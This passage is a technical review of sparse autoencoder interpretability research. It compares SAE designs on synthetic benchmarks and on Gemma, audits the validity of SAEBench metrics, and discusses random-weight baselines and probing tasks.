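Here wⱼ is the direction of latent j, dᵢ is the direction of its paired feature, and the sum runs over all pairs. A latent that has absorbed "dog" into "golden retriever" has a similarity of 0.71 with either feature. Chance-level MCC is above zero because even a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest feature.

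The F1 score measures whether the latents fire on the right inputs. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings where the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances where the latent fires, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If a "dog" latent fires on 70 of 100 dog inputs and nowhere else, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.7 and its F1 is 0.82. The latent's direction could still be perfect, in which case MCC would not reflect the 30 missed inputs.

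Several latents can match the same feature and all score well on F1, so a high F1 score does not show that an SAE has found many different features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the share of distinct matches separately.

### Results on the known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with L0 between 15 and 45, using five random seeds at each setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance in the activations but scored poorly on both recovery measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell between them and had nearly identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. For most designs, variation between seeds was too small to see on the published plots, so chance is unlikely to explain the order.

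Even the best SAEs recovered the features imperfectly. Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, whereas supervised probes (linear classifiers trained on the true labels) averaged 0.974. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probes covered the 4,096 most frequent features and each SAE was scored on whichever features its latents resembled. Still, the probe scores show that the activations contain information that a linear classifier can extract. SAEs also trail supervised probes on language models.

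Increasing L0, the number of active latents, raises an SAE's recall but lowers its precision, because latents fire more often both when their features are present and when they are absent. At the lowest L0, Matryoshka SAEs lost much of their advantage. Many of their latents had almost stopped firing, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider a training problem rather than a basic flaw in the design.

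### Why overlap helps Matching Pursuit reconstruct

To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well without finding the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more even though its MCC and F1 fell.

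The search may produce false firings because any latent that overlaps with the residual improves the reconstruction, whether or not that latent's feature is present. When the latent directions have unit length, each step reduces the squared size of the residual by exactly (w · rₜ)². Suppose the residual comes from a rare feature that has no latent. If the 4,096 latents pointed in random directions, the best-fitting one would remove about 1% of the squared residual in 1,536 dimensions and about 6% in 256. The search picks the best-fitting latent at every step, even for a gain this small, and each such pick counts as a false firing.

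An ordinary encoder has less opportunity to do this. It computes all its latents at once from the original activation, so it can't select a latent because it happens to fit what the others left over. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe Matching Pursuit as overfitting the noise created by overlap, and suggest this may be why simple encoders are so hard to beat.

### The case for agreement with language models

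Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models because the benchmark reproduces five patterns already seen in them. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct worse but learn better latents, while Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well, SAEs do worse than supervised probes, and changing L0 trades precision against recall.

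The main comparison is with *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M and scored them on eight metrics. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight, especially when L0 was between 40 and 200. Those five metrics included absorption and a test of whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. When L0 was below 100, the reconstruction ranking from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. The designs in both studies therefore rank similarly, although the SAEBench metrics are indirect and noisy, and Chanin later audited several of them.

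This agreement is informative because a generator with the wrong structure could have produced a different order. But all five patterns were known before the benchmark appeared, so they don't test whether it can predict new results. A stronger test would be to rank several new designs on SynthSAEBench before training them on a language model.

The hierarchy may also favour Matryoshka SAEs. About two-thirds of the synthetic features belong to trees, which Matryoshka SAEs were designed to handle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same ranking with trees of up to six levels, but they report no test without a hierarchy. They also adjusted some training settings to the synthetic data, including a new auxiliary loss that revives inactive latents in Matryoshka SAEs.

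The ranking held under most changes to the generator. Matryoshka stayed ahead on recovery and Matching Pursuit stayed ahead on reconstruction when features were more strongly correlated, correlated in different patterns, or rarer. However, the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amounts of correlation, hierarchy and overlap, because the true features of language models are unknown. Real activations may also have properties that the generator leaves out.

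Changing how much a feature's strength varies between firings did change which design had the best MCC. By default, the standard deviation of a feature's strength is usually below 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. At high values, MCC rose for every design while F1 and reconstruction fell, and the L1 SAE had the best MCC. They don't know why L1 does so well there. They think MCC rises because strong firings make a feature's direction stand out, and F1 falls because weak firings are hard to tell from overlap.

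The top of that range is extreme. With an average strength of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the sampled strengths are negative, and the generator sets them to zero. Still, the MCC ranking depends on a setting that no one has measured in a language model. On Gemma, the L1 SAE had the worst reconstruction and trailed every other design on four further metrics, so someone who chose an SAE by its MCC in the high-variation setting would have chosen poorly. One could rule out that setting because it disagrees with Gemma, but the benchmark's agreement with Gemma would then partly result from the choice of settings.

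### Matching Pursuit from a small tree to Gemma 2

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced Matching Pursuit SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. They start from evidence that models represent parent and child concepts in perpendicular directions, while siblings may overlap. Matching Pursuit seems well suited to this structure, because after each step the residual is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. For example, after the encoder selects a latent for "dog", it selects the next latent to fit what "dog" does not explain.

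Costa and colleagues built a synthetic test with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven are parents, and three of those have three children each. The researchers varied how much features at the same level overlapped and compared the learned directions with the true ones. L1 and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into their children. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this but pushed siblings apart, and some runs failed. Matching Pursuit recovered the features perfectly when the correlation between siblings was 0 or 0.3 and partly at 0.6, but every design did badly at 0.9.

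Costa and colleagues' tests on trained models mostly used vision models and measured other qualities. On four models, Matching Pursuit explained more variance than the alternatives at the same sparsity. On models that handle both images and text, more of its latents responded to both. The only language model was a four-layer transformer trained on children's stories. For that model, they measured reconstruction and how much the directions overlapped, but not whether the latents matched known concepts. They say they did not set out to propose a superior design.

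Chanin (2025) then tried the method on Gemma 2 2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, training SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens. Matching Pursuit again reconstructed best and Matryoshka worst. But on more than 140 classification datasets, classifiers restricted to 1 or 16 latents did worse with Matching Pursuit than with BatchTopK or Matryoshka. Matching Pursuit was supposed to solve absorption, but it also had much more of it.

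| Test | Score | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 20-feature tree | Match with true directions | Matching Pursuit, then Matryoshka and BatchTopK with different faults |
| SynthSAEBench | MCC and F1 | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, Matching Pursuit |
| Gemma 2 2B | Absorption | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, Matching Pursuit |
| SynthSAEBench | Reconstruction | Matching Pursuit, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
| Gemma 2 2B | Reconstruction | Matching Pursuit, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |

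The ranking for feature recovery therefore reversed between the small tree and Gemma, while the ranking for reconstruction stayed the same. The evidence for the reversal is good but not conclusive. Chanin calls the experiment "not a rigorous analysis", and it compares only a few SAEs without error bars. It also uses a different absorption score from the one Costa and colleagues used. Chanin's score measures whether the main latents for a word's first letter fail on some words while other latents supply the same information. Chanin could think of no reason why this score would be unfair to Matching Pursuit.

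Results on SynthSAEBench agree with those on Gemma, so synthetic data does not favour Matching Pursuit in general. The two synthetic tests differ in ways that could affect the ranking. The small tree has as many dimensions as features, so its features overlap only where Costa and colleagues added overlap, which was between features at the same level. SynthSAEBench has 21 times as many features as dimensions, and the autoencoders trained on it have too few latents to represent every feature.

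The rule for stopping the search may matter too. In the small test, the search continued until almost nothing remained or the set of chosen latents stopped changing, so there was no penalty for using an extra latent. The other designs had to average 1.36 active latents, the true number. Limiting the number of steps favors absorption in Matching Pursuit. For the input d₁ + d₂, a pure "dog" latent has a dot product of 1 with the activation, but a mixed latent along (d₁ + d₂)/√2 has a dot product of 1.41, so the search picks the mixed latent and finishes in one step. Chanin similarly argues that absorption improves reconstruction at a given L0, so an encoder that is better at reconstruction may also absorb more. Running Matching Pursuit on the small tree with a fixed number of steps would show how much the stopping rule contributes.

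Matching Pursuit also requires more computation. Each step of the search takes as much as encoding with an ordinary SAE, and the slower versions took about a day to train, compared with about two hours for a conventional SAE. Chanin recommends Matching Pursuit to researchers developing new SAE designs, but not as a first choice for interpreting language models.

### Other expressive encoders

Other complex encoders may still work despite Matching Pursuit's poor record. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an ordinary SAE encoder, which applies one linear map and one nonlinearity, can't recover every sparse combination of overlapping features, even when recovery is possible in principle. They compare it with an MLP encoder and two methods that use optimisation. Sparse coding has no trained encoder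 and solves an optimisation problem for every input. A hybrid keeps the directions an ordinary SAE has learned but finds the firing strengths by optimisation.

The main synthetic test has 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the feature directions and the firing strengths, sparse coding matched the true strengths over 10% better than the MLP and the SAE, and the MLP was only slightly ahead of the SAE. Sparse coding and the MLP both recovered the directions about 10% better than the SAE.

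O'Neill and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE, an MLP version and a sparse coding version on GPT-2 small, and sampled 500 latents from each. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of every latent, and a second copy used the explanation to predict which examples would activate the latent. The median F1 for these predictions was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding.

Sparse coding beat the MLP at recovering firing strengths on synthetic data but clearly lost to it on GPT-2. This is numerically a reversal, but it is weak evidence about the methods themselves. O'Neill and colleagues did not optimise sparse coding for the larger experiment and think poor training probably explains its low score. Sparse coding also had a higher reconstruction error than the other two methods. The metric changed too, from how well a method recovered known firing strengths to how well a language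 model could explain the latents.

The MLP's advantage over the ordinary SAE is more consistent, since the MLP did at least as well in both settings. SynthSAEBench did not include an MLP encoder, so its warning about expressive encoders is based only on Matching Pursuit. An MLP may not have the same weakness, because it computes all its latents in one pass and does not search for latents to fit the remainder. It would be useful to run an MLP encoder on SynthSAEBench and to measure its absorption on Gemma.

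### Chess and Othello models

Models trained on board games fall between synthetic data and ordinary language models. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two transformers trained to predict moves from written records of chess and Othello games. The models never saw a board, but linear probes can recover its state from their activations. The board state provides a list of features that a good SAE should find, such as "there is a knight on f3", but the models learned how to represent those features during training.

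Karvonen and colleagues introduced two scores. Coverage takes each feature on the list, finds the latent that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores. Board reconstruction identifies latents that are at least 95% precise for some feature, then uses them to predict the pieces on the board in new games. The table gives the best results for any SAE.

| Game and score | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
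|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Board scores are much higher than coverage because many latents represent combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. When such a latent is active, it reliably indicates that each piece is present, but it is inactive on most boards that have only one of them.

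The study compared L1 SAEs with two newer designs. Gated SAEs determine which latents fire separately from how strongly they fire. P-annealing, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced, changes the L1 penalty to Σ fᵢᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, a latent of strength 5 adds only 1.4 times as much to the penalty as one of strength 1, so the penalty approximates the number of active latents. P-annealing consistently beat L1 SAEs and had coverage similar to that of Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation to run.

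*SAEBench* later included all three designs. On Gemma, p-annealing and Gated SAEs both still beat L1 on reconstruction, absorption and several other measures. The two had nearly tied earlier, but here p-annealing consistently had less absorption and Gated SAEs reconstructed better. There were early signs of this difference on the board games, where Gated SAEs sometimes preserved the model's predictions better.

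Only one result suggests a reversal. L1 SAEs with L0 above 200 scored best on the SAEBench metric most like coverage, which tests how well a single latent can classify a text. The reversal is tentative because those SAEs use more active latents than researchers normally allow, and the scores for all designs fall in a narrow, noisy range.

The board-game study included neither Matryoshka nor BatchTopK SAEs, so it can't show whether Matryoshka's lead was predictable. That lead also doesn't hold on every language model. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage at removing an irrelevant cue from a classifier on Gemma 2 2B, but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the test's reliance on concepts such as professions, which the smaller model handles less well.

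## Whether sparse autoencoder benchmark scores track feature recovery

The evidence that SAE rankings on SynthSAEBench match those on Gemma 2 2B depends on *SAEBench*, whose metrics mostly measure feature recovery indirectly. Chanin's May 2026 audit tested six of these metrics. On synthetic data, sparse probing tracked the recovery of true features fairly well. Targeted probe perturbation did not track it at the standard setting, and the result for spurious correlation removal changed sign depending on how many latents the test removed. Even the better metrics rarely distinguished between SAEs of similar design.

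### How the metrics work

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a text is in French. They run each text through the SAE, average every latent over the text's tokens, and keep the k latents (with k between 1 and 5) whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. They then train a linear classifier on those latents and report its accuracy on new texts. A later version, sae-probes, covers 113 datasets and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation.

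Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, it learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. A second classifier learns gender alone, and the test sets to zero the N latents that contribute most to it. If those latents carry gender and little else, the first classifier should now do better on a balanced set of biographies:

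SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 72% and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which needs no biased data, trains one classifier per class, such as dentist or architect, and zeroes the N latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others'. If zeroing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by an average of 5, the score is 0.15. Karvonen and colleagues mainly report SCR and TPP with N = 20. They found that the order of SAE designs was stable for N from 5 to 50 but not at 500. Chanin treats N = 10 as standard and calls it "top-10".

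Automated interpretation measures how well a description of a latent predicts which passages activate it. A language model reads passages that strongly activate the latent and describes what they have in common. In a second call, the model uses the description to judge which of 14 other passages activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these judgements. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so a judge that answered "no" every time would score about 0.71 if none of those ten activated the latent.

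RAVEL tests whether editing an SAE's latents can change one fact without changing others. The SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a learned mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The language model then completes sentences about Paris. The cause score measures how often the chosen attribute changes (Paris is now in Japan), and the isolation score measures how often other attributes stay the same (Parisians still speak French). The main score, disentanglement, is the average of the two. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, with cause near 0 and isolation near 1.

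### Noise from repeating a test

Chanin measured scoring noise with five reruns on an SAE with 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. The last column gives the standard deviation across these runs as a share of the average score.

| Metric | Average score | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3% |
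| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 4.4% |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.351 | 6.2% |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 23% |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.025 | 39% |

These percentages favour metrics on which even an untrained SAE scores well. Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights, matched in L0 to a trained SAE with 16,000 latents. On a reduced set of tasks, the random SAE scored 0.744 on sparse probing and the trained SAE scored 0.858, so training accounts for only 0.114 of the score. Noise of 0.004 is about 3.5% of that gap. On SCR, the random SAE scored zero, and noise on the full set of tasks was about 3% of the trained SAE's top-10 score. Relative to the gap between trained and random SAEs, SCR at top-10 is about as repeatable as sparse probing, while TPP is still much noisier than either.

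### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Scores for sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement rose during training. SCR and TPP scores at top-500 fell for all four SAEs. At top-10, TPP rose, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

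Chanin regards a falling score as a clear fault because training should improve an SAE. The fall at top-500 casts little doubt on the published rankings, because Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on N = 20. The fall in SCR at top-10 is more serious, but it could reflect a real loss, because training optimizes for reconstruction and sparsity, which can encourage absorption. Measuring absorption at the same checkpoints would help separate the two explanations.

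### Agreement on different and similar SAEs

The metrics ranked those four SAEs moderately similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 across pairs of metrics. Chanin then compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, from one to four. The average correlation for these was 0.08. Even the sparse probing rankings for 1 latent and for 10 latents had a correlation of −0.4 with each other.

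With only four SAEs in each group, a single correlation is very imprecise. The four SAEs may also be so nearly equal that they have no meaningful order, so low agreement doesn't mean that the metrics measure conflicting things. Repeated training gives better evidence. Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka designs with three random seeds and divided the variance of each score among the design, the training seed, and fluctuation between checkpoints.

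| Metric | Design | Training seed | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, top-10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

SAE design explained more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores Chanin examined. Four of the seven were reconstruction and related basic measures, and the other three were RAVEL disentanglement and two versions of sae-probes. Design explained little of the variance in ordinary sparse probing scores, even though they were among the most repeatable on a fixed SAE. Rescoring the same SAE doesn't reveal this problem because the noise comes from training the SAE, not from scoring it.

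For nine of the 34 scores, a different design came out best with each seed. Random choices among four designs would produce this 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores, and Chanin does not count it as separate evidence. The variance results are enough to raise doubts about published winners. Many new SAE designs are small changes to existing ones, and if researchers train each version once, the winner may depend on the seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several values of L0, which should average out some of this noise. Larger gaps, such as Matryoshka's 30–40% lead on SCR and absorption, are less likely to depend on the seed.

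### Correlation with known features

Because a repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, using five designs at seven values of L0, and built synthetic versions of three metrics to test this. The sparse probing tasks involve detecting whether a particular feature is firing, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". TPP uses groups of four sibling features in place of professions, and SCR uses pairs of features from different trees.

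The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the two measures of recovery, MCC (how well latent directions match true features) and F1 (whether latents fire on the right inputs). It covers features common enough that an SAE with 4,096 latents should represent them.

| Metric | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
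| Sparse probing, single features | 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | Top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | Top-500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | Top-10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | Top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks MCC at every setting, but its ability to distinguish between good SAEs is limited. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at top-10 is unrelated to MCC. SCR tracks MCC fairly well at top-10, but at top-500 SAEs with higher MCC tend to score worse.

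Chanin built a perfect SAE whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored it on SCR even at top-10. This is possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, so zeroing ten also removes nine that the classifier may need. The problem would grow as more latents are zeroed. Top-500 removes 12% of all latents in these small SAEs, compared with less than 1% in an SAE with 65,000. The negative correlation at top-500 may therefore exaggerate how badly SCR performs at that setting on language models.

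TPP's top-10 score rises during training but does not track MCC, while its top-500 score tracks MCC but falls during training. At least one of these tests, whether a score rises during training or whether it tracks MCC, must therefore be a poor guide to TPP's value on language models.

Chanin accepts a metric if it tracks either MCC or F1, but a badly broken SAE could score well on a metric that meets this standard. In a control on Gemma, he shuffled a trained SAE's directions, so each latent kept its firing pattern but got another latent's direction. The scores for sparse probing (0.858 before, 0.857 after) and automated interpretation (0.790 both times) barely changed, because neither uses the directions. MCC would not change, because it matches the set of learned directions to the true ones regardless of when each latent fires. SCR fell from 0.208 to zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004 and RAVEL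 from 0.697 to 0.290. SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against using, therefore detect a fault that sparse probing cannot.

### Disagreement between synthetic models

Chanin repeated the test on three modified versions of the synthetic model. In one, the strength of features varied 2.5 times as much as before. In another, features fired half as often, and in the third, 1.5 times as often. The table gives correlations with MCC among trained SAEs.

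| Synthetic model | Sparse probing, 16 latents | SCR, top-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| More variable strengths | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Features fire less often | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Features fire more often | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Depending on the synthetic model, SCR's correlation ranges from 0.90 to −0.10, which would make it either an excellent metric or a useless one. Chanin considers this difference too large to come from the random choice of tasks. However, each modified model had only five trained SAEs. Five SAEs ranked at random would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, and each correlation is uncertain by roughly ±0.5, so the difference is suggestive at best.

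TPP's correlation with MCC also depended on the model. When Chanin included the perfect SAE and the deliberately damaged ones, the correlation at top-10 was 0.18 on the standard model but 0.75, 0.65 and 0.77 on the modified ones. Such extreme cases make any metric look better, and they were four of the nine SAEs on each modified model. Still, TPP's failure may be specific to the standard model.

Two teams have also obtained opposite rankings of SAE designs from the same synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on SynthSAEBench. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on that data and found Matryoshka the worst. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between true features and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The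 order was the same at an L0 of 100.

Training settings are a likely cause. Korznikov and colleagues reused settings from a simpler synthetic test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted theirs to SynthSAEBench. The simpler test had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. The two designs are closely related and perform similarly on Gemma, so the gap seems more likely to reflect training on that data than a general advantage of TopK. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

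### SAEs with frozen random parts

To test how well an SAE can score on a language model when it can't learn properly, Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with one part fixed at random values. With a frozen decoder, the latent directions are random, but the encoder still learns when each latent should fire. With a frozen encoder, the SAE learns the directions, but the encoder weights that help determine when each latent fires are random, and only the firing thresholds are learned. In "soft-frozen" SAEs, directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma's layer 12, averaged over three seeds.

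| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so high scores cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

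However, "match" overstates how well the baselines did. The headline figures compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each metric (the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL), and no single baseline came close on every metric. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the baselines perform equally well.

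Some of the apparent ties occur where the metric has little to measure. On Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on RAVEL, about what an edit that changed nothing would score. On layer 12, where editing worked, the trained SAEs significantly beat every baseline except the soft-frozen one. For probing, Karvonen and colleagues found that classifiers reading the residual stream's own dimensions reached 0.65 on that layer, barely below the soft-frozen SAE's 0.659.

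Soft-frozen latents can also learn a good deal about real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that an arbitrary feature falls within reach of any latent, but their calculation only covers exact matches. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction r, which in 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to a true feature's direction u. The latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6u, which keeps a similarity of 0.8 with r and reaches 0.6 with u. Without any movement, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

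When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the possible match with u to 0.31, RAVEL fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. A high RAVEL score therefore doesn't require close alignment with true features. The frozen decoder's good probing score is less surprising, since probing uses only the encoder, which is free to learn. Chanin's SAE with random weights throughout is a fairer test of whether the metrics can detect a complete failure to learn, and it scored below the trained SAE on all six metrics.

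### SAEs on randomly initialised transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead trained complete SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Two versions replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained token embeddings, and the other randomised them too. A third version used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random embedding every time it appeared.

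They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 latents from each. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent, then judged whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated it. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones.

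A random transformer can produce interpretable latents because it still gives the same token similar activations each time. For example, one latent from an untrained model fired on the word "papers". Such a latent is easy to describe correctly, but the description reflects the input text, not anything the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does distinguish trained models from randomised ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. Entropy increased in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. Their result is that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned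 features. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find such features in trained models.

Karvonen and colleagues responded by comparing SAEs on trained and untrained versions of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The SAEs on the trained model did much better at sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better at automated interpretation. They suggest that their different scoring method may partly explain why they found a gap, although Heap and colleagues tried a similar method and got overlapping scores. The advantage on probing comes partly from the models themselves, since a classifier using the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. TPP was higher on the untrained model, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the lower starting accuracy of its classifiers.

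These experiments bear only indirectly on rankings of SAE designs. Researchers compare designs on the same trained model, so a metric could rank them correctly even if it gives similar scores for that model and a random one. But if simple single-token latents are enough for a high score, a design will not score higher on automated interpretation for finding more abstract features.

### Circularity in the validation

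The arguments for trusting synthetic data and for trusting the metrics partly depend on each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso supported SynthSAEBench by showing that it reproduced patterns SAEBench had found on Gemma. Chanin's audit then used SynthSAEBench to decide which SAEBench metrics are valid. Chanin also helped write both benchmarks, so the benchmarks and the audit may share assumptions about what features are.

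Matryoshka's lead on Gemma came from five metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. SCR and TPP fail the audit, which does not cover absorption. Synthetic data cannot validate RAVEL, because RAVEL needs a real language model to edit. Sparse probing passes, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it barely distinguished the designs. If the audit is right, the Gemma results support the synthetic ranking less than they first seemed to. But if SynthSAEBench does not resemble language models, the audit's correlations with MCC are little help in choosing metrics for those models.

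Chanin ran the tests of noise and training on language models, so they don't have this problem. They show that TPP is too noisy at small N to compare two SAEs from single runs, and that most metrics cannot distinguish close variants. The claim that TPP at top-10 is unrelated to feature recovery rests only on synthetic data, and three of the four synthetic models give it little support.

Models that learned from real data but have partly known features would be a more independent check. The chess and Othello models are one option, although their coverage score is so similar to sparse probing that the two would probably agree anyway. Another is the sparse transformer trained on children's stories, where the units behind each MLP's output are known. Researchers could train SAEs on those outputs and test whether SCR, TPP and automated interpretation give higher scores to the SAEs that recover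 the units.

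## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines on practical tasks

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so an SAE could lead on every metric and still be a poor choice for a practical task. Several studies from 2025 compared SAEs with simpler methods, including linear classifiers, prompting and the plain dimensions of a model's activations. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, the simpler methods usually beat SAEs. That result is different from a ranking reversal among SAE designs, for which there is much less evidence.

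### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the layer 20 activations at the last token. Their baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on those activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The SAE probes worked like SAEBench's sparse probing, but used 16 or 128 latents from only the last token.

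For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the probe with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing by test score would have put SAE probes ahead on some datasets by luck, because there were so many probes to compare. When training data were plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe had the best validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding probes can lower the average because some score best on validation data by chance and then do worse on test data than the probes they replaced.

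SAE probes seemed more likely to help when the data were poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents has less room to overfit.

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding them |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding them |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
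| Shifted data | Eight test sets with changes such as translation or altered names | Often generalised worse than logistic regression |

The task for one of the shifted datasets was to recognise the phrase "living room", and a single latent reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent had learned the English phrase and did not fire on the French one.

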